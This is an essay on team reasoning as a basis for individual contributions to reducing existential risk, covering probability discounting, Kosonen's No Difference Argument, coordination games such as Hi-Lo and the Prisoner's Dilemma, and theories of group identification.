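# Group identification and assurance as preconditions for team reasoning about existential risk

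## One contributor's tiny chance and the question "What should we do?"

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other equally permanent loss to humanity's prospects. Common examples are synthetic pathogens, asteroids and artificial intelligence (AI) systems. For nearly everyone who gives money or works to reduce such risks, the chance that their own contribution makes the difference between catastrophe and survival is minute, though the chance that everyone's contributions together make that difference may be well worth acting on. Team reasoning is a theory of decision that offers one way to base the individual's choice on the group's chance. A person who reasons as part of a team works out which combination of actions would be best for the group, then does her own part of it. Economists and philosophers disagree over when she may reason this way. She has to identify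 with the group, and on some versions of the theory she also needs assurance that the other members reason as she does.

Even a tiny chance of making a difference can justify contributing, for anyone who weighs each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), argued that effects on the far future are the most important consideration when a society or an individual decides how to spend money, and when an individual chooses a career. So many people may live in the future that a minute chance of securing their existence can outweigh a sure benefit to people alive today.

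A swindler can exploit the same arithmetic. In the thought experiment called Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks for a little money and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension in return. He is almost certainly lying. But as long as his victim gives the promise some chance above zero, the stranger can keep raising the number of days until paying has the higher expected value. One solution is probability discounting, which Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714. It means treating probabilities below some threshold as zero when making decisions.

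People disagree about how small a probability must be before it can be ignored. The philosopher Petra Kosonen collects several proposed thresholds in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022). Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man dies within the day, which sensible people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Bradley Monton, a present-day defender of discounting small probabilities, puts his threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion and thinks others may reasonably choose differently.

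### The No Difference Argument and the asteroid

Discounting small probabilities appears to take away a small donor's reason to fund work on existential risk. Kosonen calls this the No Difference Argument. It holds that a given person is so unlikely to affect whether an existential catastrophe occurs that she should ignore the possibility. In Kosonen's example, a donor named Shivani has $10,000. She can save two or three lives by giving it to the Against Malaria Foundation, or she can fund work on making AI safe. AI may cause a catastrophe, or not, whatever she does, so she has a reason to fund AI safety only if her money might prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. Kosonen puts the chance of that at 1 in 10 billion, which Buffon and Condorcet would ignore but Monton would not. If Shivani treats it as zero, she has no reason to fund AI safety, and giving to the malaria charity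 is the better choice.

Kosonen's technical objection is that the argument works only if Shivani adds up the probabilities of all the ways her gift could prevent an AI catastrophe and compares the total with her threshold. She could instead divide the possibilities so finely that each has a negligible probability, including those that nobody would want to ignore. Dividing them by how good or bad the result would be looks less arbitrary, but then the method can rank one option above another that does at least as well in every case and better in one. Kosonen allows that somebody may yet find a better way of dividing them, so the objection is not decisive.

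Her more general reply uses an asteroid. It is heading for Earth and will almost certainly hit unless something stops it. There are many defence systems, and each has (unrealistically, as she grants) only a tiny probability of hitting the asteroid. If enough of them fire, one will very probably succeed. Firing has a small cost, ε. An operator in charge of one system faces these possibilities:

| | Collision whatever she does | Collision unless she fires | No collision whatever she does |
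|---|---|---|---|
| **Fire** | Collision, at cost ε | No collision, at cost ε | No collision, at cost ε |
| **Do nothing** | Collision | Collision | No collision |

The probability that her shot is decisive is below the threshold, so she deletes that case, the middle column. In the remaining cases, firing achieves nothing and leaves her worse off by ε, so she doesn't fire. All the other operators reason the same way, so no one fires and the asteroid hits.

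Suppose there are ten million defences, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of a hit. Each defence's chance is below Condorcet's threshold, but if all of them fire, the chance of at least one hit is above 99.99 per cent.

Derek Parfit calls this kind of trap an Each-We Dilemma. If each person does better by the standard of some theory, all of them together do worse by that same standard. The usual way out is to multiply the chance of making a difference by the size of that difference. A voter is very unlikely to decide an election, but if she does, she affects millions of people, so her vote may have a large expected benefit. Someone who discounts small chances treats hers as zero, which makes the expected benefit zero too.

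Kosonen argues that to avoid the trap, discounters have to consider other people's choices and ask whether the collective has a non-negligible probability of making a difference, a principle she calls Collective Difference-Making. Discounters who follow it can still refuse the mugger. He either has magical powers or has none, so the chance that anyone receives the happy days stays just as small however many people pay him. The asteroid defences succeed or fail independently, so their chances accumulate. Kosonen thinks that spending on AI safety is like the defences in that contributors together plausibly have a chance of making a difference that is too large to ignore, even on cautious estimates.

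She then argues by cases. If Collective Difference-Making is plausible, the No Difference Argument fails. If it is implausible, discounters cannot escape Each-We Dilemmas, so discounting is implausible too. This challenges anyone who would use discounting to dismiss existential risk, although a stubborn discounter could accept the dilemmas to avoid paying muggers. It is a much weaker answer to Shivani, who still wants to know why the group's probability should count in a decision that is hers alone.

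Kosonen (2023) reissued the argument as a working paper, *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*. A reader pressed this point in a comment under *Summary*, a forum post that condenses it, asking why a person should care about a collective probability rather than the differences between the options she actually has, since she can't choose what everyone else does.

A similar exchange followed another forum post, *Some thoughts on fanaticism*. The post notes that driving one mile without a seatbelt adds a negligible risk of death, but the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, so a sensible driver adopts a policy of always wearing the belt. It argues that a $10 gift may likewise be part of humanity's strategy to spend a trillion dollars on existential risk, and that the donor should judge the strategy. One commenter accepts this reasoning only for seatbelts.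 A driver who talks herself out of wearing the belt today may well do so again tomorrow, so her decision affects her own later ones, but a donor's decision has hardly any effect on what other donors give. The objection is fair, because extending the reasoning from one driver's many trips to many donors' separate gifts needs its own argument.

Kosonen sketches several possible reasons for a person to contribute despite a tiny chance of making a difference, without committing herself to any. Groups may have reasons for action that carry over to their members. A person may help to cause an outcome even though her act is not decisive. A rule-consequentialist follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, and "reduce existential risk" is presumably among them. An evidential decision theorist treats her own choice as evidence of what similar people will choose. Kosonen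 does not list team reasoning, but it is a natural addition because it is a theory of how a person gets from "we should" to "I should".

### Two puzzles for game theory

Robert Sugden (from 1993) and Michael Bacharach (from 1999) developed the theory of team reasoning separately. Natalie Gold's survey *Team Reasoning* draws on the work of both and begins with the two games that prompted the theory.

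One of them is Hi-Lo. Two players each choose "high" or "low" without knowing what the other has chosen. If they match on high they get 2 each, if they match on low they get 1 each, and if they fail to match they get nothing. (In each cell Player 1's payoff comes first.)

| | Player 2: high | Player 2: low |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: high** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden 2007) reports that the overwhelming majority of people choose high in experiments that give the two options neutral labels. Standard game theory, however, provides no way to derive that answer.

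In the standard theory, each player chooses a best reply, the action with the highest expected payoff given her beliefs about what the other player will do. If Player 2 chooses high with probability p, Player 1's expected payoff is 2p from high and 1 − p from low, so she should choose high if p is more than one third and low if it is less. Player 1 knows that Player 2 is rational, but a rational Player 2 has the same problem, and will choose high only if she thinks it likely enough that Player 1 will. To find p, Player 1 has to work out what Player 2 expects of her, which depends on what Player 2 thinks Player 1 expects, and so on without end. High is the right choice for both if both expect high, and low is if both expect low, so each matching pair is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions from which neither player can gain by departing alone. Both players prefer (high, high), but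 neither uses that fact in calculating her best reply.

Player 1 could try to escape the circular reasoning by treating Player 2's choice as a coin toss and setting p at one half. High would then follow, and Gold and Sugden accept that inference as valid. But a p of one half does not follow from the assumption that both players are rational and know the payoffs. Without perfect rationality, the choice of High is easy to explain, because most plausible theories of imperfect players predict that they are more likely to choose the option with the bigger payoff. Gold and Sugden reasonably find it unsatisfactory to need a theory of people's imperfections to explain such a transparent choice.

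The other game is the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1: defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here best-reply reasoning gives a definite answer, which is to defect. Defecting brings 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. So both players defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. But when people play the game once, anonymously and for money, typically between 40 and 50 per cent of them cooperate, a figure that Gold and Sugden take from work by Sally in 1995.

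The asteroid case has much the same structure. A discounter would judge that each operator does better to leave her system idle, whatever the other operators do. But the motives are different. The operators may be perfectly altruistic and all accept the same moral theory, yet the asteroid still hits them.

Better motives do not necessarily solve even the original games. The game theorist Ken Binmore holds that rational players in a true Prisoner's Dilemma must defect. If people do cooperate, he argues, then the payoffs in the table do not represent what they care about, and the theorist should write down different numbers. Gold and Sugden try this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. If both players care only about the average of the two payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth 8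 to each of them, mutual defection 6, and a mismatch 5. These two entirely public-spirited players are now in a version of Hi-Lo, and best-reply reasoning still does not tell them to cooperate, since each should defect if she expects the other to. Similarly, most donors and researchers presumably want humanity to survive, but that shared aim does not by itself settle what each of them should do.

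### The basic schema

Gold and Sugden trace the puzzles of Hi-Lo and the Prisoner's Dilemma to the question each player asks, "What should I do?", which has no determinate answer in Hi-Lo. If the players instead ask "What should we do?", the obvious answer in Hi-Lo is that both choose high, and "both cooperate" is at least a credible answer in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Gold and Sugden defend reasoning from the question "What should we do?" by comparing it with a piece of individual reasoning that everyone accepts: I can go left or right, going left leads to the outcome I want more, so I should go left. The argument keeps the same form if "I" becomes "we" and single actions become pairs of actions, so it would be odd to accept one version as valid and reject the other. Yet in the Prisoner's Dilemma the two versions lead to conflicting conclusions, "I should defect" and "we should not both defect".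 Gold and Sugden explain the conflict by arguing that the premises are inconsistent, because each version assumes a different unit of agency, that is, a different view of who is choosing. A player who reasons about how to get what she wants cannot, in the same piece of reasoning, treat herself as both a separate agent and part of a larger one.

They therefore write the unit of agency into the premises. In their basic schema, seen from the viewpoint of one member, S is a group, U is a function that ranks outcomes for the group, and A is a plan that assigns an action to every member:

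1. I am a member of S.
2. It is common knowledge in S that every member identifies with S.
3. It is common knowledge in S that every member wants U to be as high as possible.
4. It is common knowledge in S that A, and no other plan, makes U as high as possible.

Conclusion: I should do my part of A.

Membership determines who "we" are. There is little to decide in a two-player game, but for existential risk S might be the staff of one laboratory, everyone who gives to AI safety, or all of humanity. The schema works for any group a person puts into it, but it does not determine which group to use. Kosonen's principle has a similar gap. She notes that someone has to determine whose choices count, and mentions children, animals and intelligent aliens as doubtful cases.

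A person identifies with a group S, in this technical sense, when she thinks of S as a single agent with a single objective and of herself as part of it. Wishing the group well is not enough, since a donor can admire everyone who works on pandemic prevention and want them to succeed while still thinking of her gift as a purely private decision.

Common knowledge is a strong requirement. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If Player 1 identifies with the pair but is unsure whether Player 2 does, she has no guarantee that Player 2 will reason as she does. Even if each knows that the other identifies with the pair, the uncertainty returns one level up if Player 1 thinks Player 2 doubts that she does. Gold and Sugden's example of what would remove this uncertainty is an open meeting where someone announces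 each premise aloud and everyone present acknowledges it.

Theorists differ over how to define U when members' interests conflict. Some use the average of the members' payoffs. Others, as Gold explains, count only plans that leave each member better off than she could make herself alone. In Hi-Lo the players' interests coincide, so U can be the payoff they share. The last premise requires a single best plan. If two plans tie for best, the schema yields no conclusion, and Gold and Sugden set such cases aside.

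Player 1 can now go through Hi-Lo again as a member of the pair. It is common knowledge between the players that both identify with the pair, that both want U to be as high as possible, and that U is 2 if both choose high, 1 if both choose low and 0 otherwise. The uniquely best plan is therefore (high, high), so Player 1 should do her part and choose high. She doesn't need a value for p to reach this conclusion. Player 2 reaches high by the same steps, and because every premise is common knowledge, Player 1 can see that Player 2 will do so. If S had only one member, this would be ordinary individual reasoning, so in this respect the schema extends the standard theory.

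Sugden and Bacharach both modify this basic version. Sugden makes assurance about the other members an explicit condition, and Bacharach allows that only some members may identify with the group. Both changes address groups that don't fully meet the basic version's premises, and contributors to reducing existential risk look like such a group. A donor in one country and a researcher in another may never learn of each other, and the contributors have never all met to acknowledge anything aloud. Do they still think of themselves as one agent with one objective, and does each have grounds for believing that the others do too?

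## When reasoning as a team changes what a contributor should do

These questions matter only if team reasoning would change a contributor's decision, and many people would give or work as they do now without it. Whether it changes a decision depends largely on how contributions combine. Gifts may add up, each with its own small chance of averting a catastrophe. A project may achieve nothing until enough people join it. Or contributors may have to divide the work, so that they don't all pay for one study while nobody pays for the next.

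### Gifts that add up

Kosonen derived Shivani's 1 in 10 billion chance from an estimate for a much larger sum than her $10,000. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction is at least 0.1 per cent over the coming century, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1 per cent of that risk. One per cent of 0.1 per cent is 1 in 100,000. Shivani's gift is one hundred-thousandth of $1 billion, so if it buys a proportional share of the benefit, its chance of making the difference is 1 in 10 billion.

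Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for such figures, but they intend them to be cautious. They report that experts tend to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI at 1 to 10 per cent, and that the median answer in a survey of 352 AI researchers was 5 per cent. Using 5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent raises Shivani's chance fiftyfold, to 1 in 200 million.

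Someone who maximises expected value can justify the gift without thinking about other donors, and for them "What should I do?" and "What should we do?" have the same answer. Kosonen calculates that about 12 trillion people are still to come if humanity lasts another 87,000 years, with a steady population of 11 billion and lives of 80 years. A 1 in 10 billion chance of securing their existence is worth 1,200 lives in expectation, while the malaria charity would save two or three.

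A donor who ignores very small probabilities may dismiss the chance that her own gift makes a difference but count the combined chance from many gifts. If returns are proportional, about 69,000 gifts like Shivani's, or $690 million, would reach Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768. Reaching Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 would take a million gifts, or $10 billion. Donors who together give $1 billion therefore have a chance that Condorcet would count but Buffon would ignore.

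These totals depend on the assumptions. Greaves and MacAskill think diminishing returns are much more likely than increasing ones, because sensible donors fund the best opportunities first. If returns diminish but the first $1 billion still averts 1 per cent of catastrophes, fewer than 69,000 gifts are enough to pass Condorcet's test, but more than a million are needed to pass Buffon's. The size of the risk matters more. If the risk is 5 per cent and returns are proportional, about 1,400 gifts are enough for Condorcet's test and 20,000 for Buffon's, though a single gift still fails both.

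For other risks, even very large groups may not have a chance that these discounters would count. Kosonen gives figures for pandemics and asteroids too, and multiplying them out gives the chance that a whole programme of spending would prevent extinction:

| | One gift of $10,000 | Whole programme | Cost of programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI safety** | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion |
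| **Pandemic prevention** | 1 in 50 trillion | about 1 in 2.2 million | $250 billion |
| **Asteroid detection** | 1 in 33,000 trillion | about 1 in 300 billion | $1.2 billion |

The pandemic estimate is very conservative, because it is for strengthening healthcare systems in general. Still, on these numbers Condorcet would ignore the whole pandemic programme as well as Shivani's part in it. Kosonen acknowledges that there may be existential risks to which people make no difference "even together". A discounter could count all three programmes as one project, but then asteroid detection would pass the threshold only because AI safety does.

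Reasoning as "we" rather than "I" helps a discounter only if she also discounts in the right way, because the result depends on which plans she compares. Suppose 100,000 donors each consider giving $10,000. If they all give, their chance of making a difference is 1 in 100,000, which passes Condorcet's threshold, so the group should prefer everyone giving to nobody giving. But if only Shivani keeps her money, the chance falls by just 1 in 10 billion. A group that compares plans two at a time and ignores negligible differences should therefore excuse Shivani to save her money, then excuse the next donor, and so on until nobody gives, which it ranks below everyone giving. The donors avoid this if they compare every plan with doing nothing, because the chances for 100,000 donors and for 99,999 both pass the threshold and the larger one is worth the extra gift. Kosonen discusses such a method,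 which she calls Baseline State Discounting, and shows that it has other problems.

Shivani must also decide how many people "we" includes. In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen suggests that "we" could be the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. A group of 1,000 donors who give $10,000 each would have a joint chance of 1 in 10 million. Kosonen leaves open whether it is enough that many other people face the same choice, or whether enough of them must also decline to discount tiny probabilities. This matters a great deal to Shivani because if 100,000 people could give but only 1,000 will, their joint chance is 1 in 10 million, not 1 in 100,000.

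A reader's comment under the interview defends discounting very small probabilities because people are bad at assigning probabilities. This is a reasonable motive and gives some support to the group's point of view. Greaves and MacAskill estimated what $1 billion would do, and Shivani's number comes from dividing their estimate. Anyone who distrusts tiny probabilities therefore has more reason to distrust her number than the group's, though the group's is also largely guesswork.

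### Greaves on collectivism and coordination

Greaves thinks individuals can see the case for collective projects without asking what the group should do. In the conference talk *Doing good together*, Greaves replies to critics such as the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who called effective altruism "profoundly individualistic". These critics complain that people who ask only what one person can achieve will pay for malaria nets and overlook political change, which requires many people.

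Greaves separates two ideas that she thinks are conflated in discussions of doing good as a group. Collectivism, as she defines it, holds that on some of the world's biggest problems one person makes no difference at all while a large group does, so people who look only at their own effect will miss the reason to act. Coordination concerns which actions people consider, which can include talking to like-minded people, making joint plans and organising a campaign, as well as funding nets on their own. Greaves rejects collectivism and accepts coordination. In her view, individuals should look for whatever they can do that adds the most expected value, and that may well be something they do with others.

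Her argument uses a supermarket that orders 25 more chickens each time it sells 25. Most purchases cause no extra deaths, so a collectivist concludes that only the shoppers as a group make a difference. But a shopper who doesn't know how many chickens have sold since the last order has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the next one. Her purchase causes 1/25 × 25 = 1 death in expectation, the same as if she had asked a farmer to kill a chicken for her.

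Greaves allows an exception when a shopper knows how the orders work and that exactly 578 other people will buy a chicken that day, because she can then be sure that her purchase triggers nothing. All 579 shoppers might know this about their own purchases, in which case none of them makes a difference individually, though together they do. Greaves finds it implausible that political campaigns are like this. Nobody who joined the 1963 March on Washington knew how many others would come, or at what size the crowd would start to have more effect. She concedes that imagining a million people doing the same thing may help a person judge the value of her own act, because very small effects are hard to see.

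When gifts add up, the expected effect of a single gift gives an expected-value maximiser a good reason to contribute, but it gives no reason to someone who ignores very small probabilities. Suppose a supermarket orders chickens a million at a time, so that each purchase has a 1 in a million chance of triggering another order. The expected number of deaths per purchase is still one, but Condorcet would treat that chance as zero and buy the chicken.

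Coordination does not help discounters much either. Suppose 100,000 of them meet and agree to give $10,000 each. Each payment still changes the probability of extinction by only 1 in 10 billion, so each donor has as little reason to pay as before the meeting. They could make the agreement all-or-nothing, so that no one pays unless everyone has signed a pledge. If all the others sign, each signature then determines whether the whole $1 billion is given. But for her own chance of preventing extinction to reach Condorcet's threshold, a donor would need to be at least 69 per cent confident that all 99,999 others will sign, which is hard when they are strangers.

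### Projects that need enough people

The altruists in Gold and Sugden's Prisoner's Dilemma don't discount anything, and they still have a problem. Because both care only about the average payoff, they face this game:

| | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: cooperate** | 8, 8 | 5, 5 |
| **Player 1: defect** | 5, 5 | 6, 6 |

Let p be the probability Player 1 assigns to Player 2 cooperating. Player 1 then expects 8p + 5(1 − p) from cooperating and 5p + 6(1 − p) from defecting, so cooperating is better only if p is more than one quarter. If each player thinks the other has a one-fifth chance of cooperating, both will defect and the average will be 6 when it could have been 8, even though neither has miscalculated or lacked concern for the other.

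Altruists don't have this problem in every Prisoner's Dilemma. If the four payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, the average is 3 when both players cooperate, 2 when one does and 1 when neither does. An altruist should then cooperate whatever she expects the other player to do, because her contribution helps either way, just as each donation helps when donations add up. The coordination problem arises only when a lone cooperator leaves the group worse off than if nobody had cooperated, with 5 instead of 6. A donor is in that position if she pays for part of a research centre that never opens.

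People who share an objective and maximise its expected value have one advantage over discounters. A contributor who expects everyone else to follow the group's best plan has no reason to depart from it, since any departure that raised U would give the group a better plan. But a worse plan can be stable in the same way. If Player 1 is sure that Player 2 will defect, cooperating would lower the average from 6 to 5.

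The more people a project needs, the more each contributor's expectations about the others matter. Suppose a research centre will open only if all of 100 donors contribute. If a donor thinks each of the others is 99 per cent likely to give, independently, the chance that her gift decides whether the centre opens is 37 per cent. If she thinks each is 90 per cent likely to give, the chance drops to about 1 in 34,000. The centre may be so valuable that a maximiser gives anyway, but with more donors or slightly more pessimism, her money will do more good elsewhere. Few real projects need every donor, and success is easier when a project can go ahead without some of them.

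Greaves's exception is therefore too narrow. She considers people who are certain that their own act will make no difference, and rightly says that such certainty is rare. But the two altruists can defect without such certainty, as long as each thinks the other is less than one quarter likely to cooperate. Greaves's objection to collectivism also doesn't address Gold and Sugden's reason for team reasoning, which is that Player 1 has no way to work out what Player 2 will do. They don't claim that individuals make no difference. If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 raises the average from 5 to 8 by cooperating too.

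How much a contributor knows about other people also affects whether expected value favours joining in. Brian Hedden's *Consequentialism and Collective Action* examines triggering cases, in which the outcome gets worse once a threshold number of people act in a certain way. In an example from Mark Budolfson, a critic of the argument from expected value, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets a neighbour burn the rest for fuel. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A customer who knows all this knows that her purchase has almost no chance of being the 18,001st, so its expected effect on production is close to zero, well below the average effect per shirt.

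Hedden replies that such slack moves the thresholds further apart but doesn't remove them, and that a rarer effect will usually be correspondingly larger. The expected effect shrinks only for someone who knows in detail where the thresholds are and what other people will do. He argues that not even industry experts know this about chicken farming. Voters often do know it, because they can learn from polls how close an election is, and a voter in a lopsided race may have little reason of this sort to vote.

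Hedden is persuasive about world markets, where people know very little. Donors to a small organisation may be closer to Richard's customers. If the organisation publishes the sum it needs to open a new programme, and its last three appeals each raised a tenth of that, a prospective donor has good evidence that her gift won't complete the total. She can also expect that other donors have read the same accounts and drawn the same conclusion. Even if they would all gladly pay their shares of the full amount, and "we should all give" is plainly the best plan, the argument from expected value gives each of them little reason to go first.

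Joint planning often ends such a stalemate. If the two altruists talk, and each comes away thinking the other at least 30 per cent likely to cooperate, each does better to cooperate. This is still individual reasoning, as Greaves would have it. A sceptic could ask why talking should change anyone's expectations. Player 2's promise gives Player 1 a reason to cooperate only if Player 1 thinks Player 2 will keep it, and Player 2 does better to keep it only if she thinks Player 1 believed her. This is the same regress as in Hi-Lo. In practice, when two people who want the same thing say "let's both cooperate", they usually consider the matter settled, and team reasoning is arguably a fair description of how they settle it. Greaves can accept that people respond to promises this way, and her advice will usually serve contributors well when they can all talk. The theories differ in practice when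 contributors are too many or too scattered to plan together.

Hedden also describes a case in which expected value gives no guidance however much people care. Infinitely many people each have a switch. If only finitely many flip their switches, everyone spends eternity in heaven, and if infinitely many do, everyone spends it in hell. No single switch can turn a finite number into an infinite one, so each person has zero chance of making things worse. The basic schema of team reasoning doesn't solve this problem, because it needs a uniquely best plan and every plan in which finitely many people flip is equally good.

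### Dividing the work

Ties of this kind also occur in ordinary projects, whenever contributors would do best by doing different things. Even the asteroid operators face a version of this problem. The first of the ten million defences to fire adds one in a million to the chance of survival. If all the others fire, the last adds only about 1 in 22 billion, because the asteroid has almost certainly been hit already. If each shot costs enough, the best plan is for some operators to fire and the rest to hold back. The operators could agree on how many should fire and still not know which of them should do it.

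A smaller example makes the difficulty easier to see. Two donors want to do the most good, and each can fund project A or project B. Each project has room for one gift, and a second gift to the same project achieves nothing. A is worth 6 to both donors and B is worth 4:

| | Donor 2: project A | Donor 2: project B |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor 1: project A** | 6, 6 | 10, 10 |
| **Donor 1: project B** | 10, 10 | 4, 4 |

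A donor who ignores everyone else will fund A, since it is the better project. If both do so, they achieve 6 and B gets nothing. A more careful donor who considers what the other will do expects 10 − 4p from A and 4 + 6p from B, where p is now the probability that the other donor picks A. She should choose B only if p is more than 60 per cent, but the other donor is doing the same calculation about her.

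Here the question "What should we do?" has an incomplete answer. The donors should split up, but they can do so in two ways, each worth 10, and the schema doesn't determine which one. If nothing distinguishes the donors and they can't communicate, the best they can do is for each to independently fund A with probability 0.6, which is worth 7.6 on average. Thinking as a team therefore gets them more than the 6 they get when both fund A, but less than the full 10.

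Greaves's position is strongest in this case. One message, "I'll take A", helps the donors more than any amount of reasoning about what the pair should do. Donor 1 doesn't even need to send the message if she gives first and makes her gift public. Donor 2 then sees that A has no room for more funding, and funds B because her own money does the most good there.

Team reasoning does better when the contributors differ in a way that affects the work. Suppose Donor 2 knows B's field well enough that her gift there is worth 5. If she funds B and Donor 1 funds A, the two gifts are worth 11, while the opposite assignment is still worth 10. Both assignments remain stable because either donor would lose by switching alone, so the donors can't use best-reply reasoning to choose between them. They can use the schema, because the first assignment is now the single best plan, but only if Donor 1 knows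 about Donor 2's expertise, Donor 2 knows that Donor 1 knows, and so on.

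## How a person comes to identify with a group

The two donors can use team reasoning to settle who funds A and who funds B only if each identifies with the pair, and knowing about each other's expertise doesn't guarantee that. In Gold and Sugden's definition, a member of a group G identifies with G if she regards it as a unit of agency with one objective. G need not include everyone whose choices affect the outcome. If 100 donors could fund a research centre, one of them might identify with the 20 who live in her city and treat the other 80 as part of the circumstances. G can even contain only her, so anyone who reasons about what to do identifies with some group.

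Gold distinguishes two parts of this definition: seeing the group as an agent, which she calls "entification", and seeing oneself as part of that agent, which is identification in the strict sense. For simplicity, she uses "identification" for both together. A team reasoner has to do both. A journalist who writes that the AI safety movement wants stricter laws treats the movement as an agent without identifying with it. An employee may do the same with her own employer, if she says that the company has decided to move to another city and then considers only how the move will affect her. She belongs to the company and thinks of it as a single agent, so she arguably satisfies Gold and Sugden's definition as worded, but she isn't reasoning as part of the company.

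### Belonging, caring and acting alike

Psychologists often use "identification" in a different sense. In social identity theory, a person's view of herself comes partly from knowing that she belongs to a group, and from the value and emotional significance she attaches to belonging. *Identity Assymetries* (2023) uses this idea to explain why teams sometimes fail to share information, as can happen when one hospital team hands a patient over to another. Someone can have a strong social identity without reasoning as part of the group. In team reasoning, identification concerns a particular decision, so two strangers can identify with each other as a pair for one move in Hi-Lo and never think of each other again.

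Sharing the group's objective, as the two altruists did, is not enough either. Gold (2014), in *Team reasoning and cooperation*, uses the term "benefactors" for people who have taken on the group's objective but still reason as individuals.

*Beyond team-directed reasoning* disputes the importance of this distinction. Its formal analysis finds that team reasoning recommends the same actions as a certain type of intention that a person can hold while reasoning as an individual. If this is correct, an important part of thinking as "we" reduces to thinking as "I" with the right preferences, and nobody could tell from a contributor's actions alone whether she identifies with the group or merely has intentions of that type. The example of the altruists is still valid, though, since neither of them could work out what to do just from wanting the highest average.

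People can act alike, or even fit their actions together, without acting as a group. Gold and Sugden's *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (2007) begins with the example of two friends travelling to Edinburgh. If one checks the train timetable while the other buys the tickets, they are going together. If they meet on the train by chance, both are going to Edinburgh, but not together.

Gold and Sugden's harder case is a game called Hawk–Dove, in which two people dispute a resource and each can either offer to share it or demand all of it and be ready to fight. They get 2 each if they share and −5 each if they fight. If one demands everything and the other gives way, they get 3 and 0. Suppose both know that whoever is in Player 1's position nearly always demands everything and the other nearly always gives way. Then each does best to follow the custom, and each one's plan rests on a true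 belief about the other's, but they aren't pursuing anything together. A small charity that leaves a field whenever a large foundation enters it may be in the same position. Their spending can fit together as well as if they had planned it jointly, even though each has only adjusted to the other.

A label is also weak evidence of group identification. A donor who calls herself an effective altruist may mean that she acts as part of the movement, or only that she agrees with its principles.

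### From noticing to acting

Gold describes three steps that lead a person to team reasoning. The person first has to notice that a group could act together. Then she has to see this as relevant to her choice, which Gold suggests is when she identifies with the group. Finally, she has to act on it.

The same steps occur in ordinary decisions. In an example Gold adapts from Sugden, a shopper sees a choice between an apple and an orange, although she could also describe her options by their positions in the crate. She may notice the positions but disregard them as irrelevant. Country of origin can matter more, since in the 1980s many people cared whether an orange came from South Africa. The origin may have no effect on a shopper's decision because she never read the label, because she read it and didn't care, or because she cared and bought the orange anyway, by mistake or from weakness of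 will. The steps also affect one another, since people who already avoid certain suppliers are more likely to look at the label.

A donor can stop short of team reasoning in the same ways. She may never have thought of her gift as part of a larger effort. She may know that thousands of other people give to the same cause but think this doesn't affect what she should do. Or she may agree that it does but still decide as an individual. An appeal that tells her how many others give might help with the first problem but not the other two.

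Theorists disagree about what takes a person from one step to the next. For Bacharach, psychological processes do all the work, while Sugden thinks that the person makes two decisions on the way. Gold compares only these two, but the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's theory of groups formed by commitment fits roughly into the same scheme:

| | Bacharach | Sugden | Gilbert |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Noticing that "we" could act** | Features of the situation catch her attention | She perceives the situation that way | Someone proposes it, or it is already obvious |
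| **Identifying with the group** | A psychological process | A decision, which requires confidence in the others | An open exchange of commitments |
| **Acting as part of it** | A psychological process that identification sets off | A decision to endorse team reasoning | Keeping the commitment |

In Sugden's account, a person could not justify her decision to identify with a group as the best means to her ends. *Team reasoning and the rational choice of payoff-dominant outcomes in games* (2018) describes the problems with arguing that identification is rational as "probably insuperable".

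### Bacharach and the "we" frame

Bacharach uses the word "frame" for the set of concepts a person uses to think about her situation. To reason as part of a team, she must have the concept "we" in her frame, and she can't put it there by deciding to. As Gold and Sugden explain, Bacharach thinks certain features of a situation tend to bring the concept to mind.

The main feature of a game that makes players more likely to identify as a group is strong interdependence. Roughly, a game has this feature if it has a Nash equilibrium that is worse for every player than some other outcome they could reach. Both (low, low) in Hi-Lo and (defect, defect) in the Prisoner's Dilemma are equilibria of this kind. A player who notices what both players could gain is more likely to see the game as a problem "for us".

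The research centre that needs all 100 donors is strongly interdependent too, because no donor can achieve anything by giving alone, yet all of them would prefer the centre to open. When gifts add up, so that each does some good on its own, donors who share an objective and maximise its expected value have a reason to give whether or not the others do. There may then be no bad equilibrium for them to escape, so Bacharach's cue is missing, but these donors also have the least need for it. Discounters do have a bad equilibrium, because each of them keeps her money whether or not the others give, although all of them may think it better that everyone gives than that nobody does.

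Other features can inhibit identification. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Player 1 may think that Player 2 could double-cross her by defecting while expecting her to cooperate. This thought may make it hard for her to see the two of them as "us". In Hi-Lo, neither player can gain at the other's expense because their payoffs are always equal. Bacharach therefore expects Hi-Lo to bring the "we" frame to mind in most people, and the Prisoner's Dilemma to do so less reliably.

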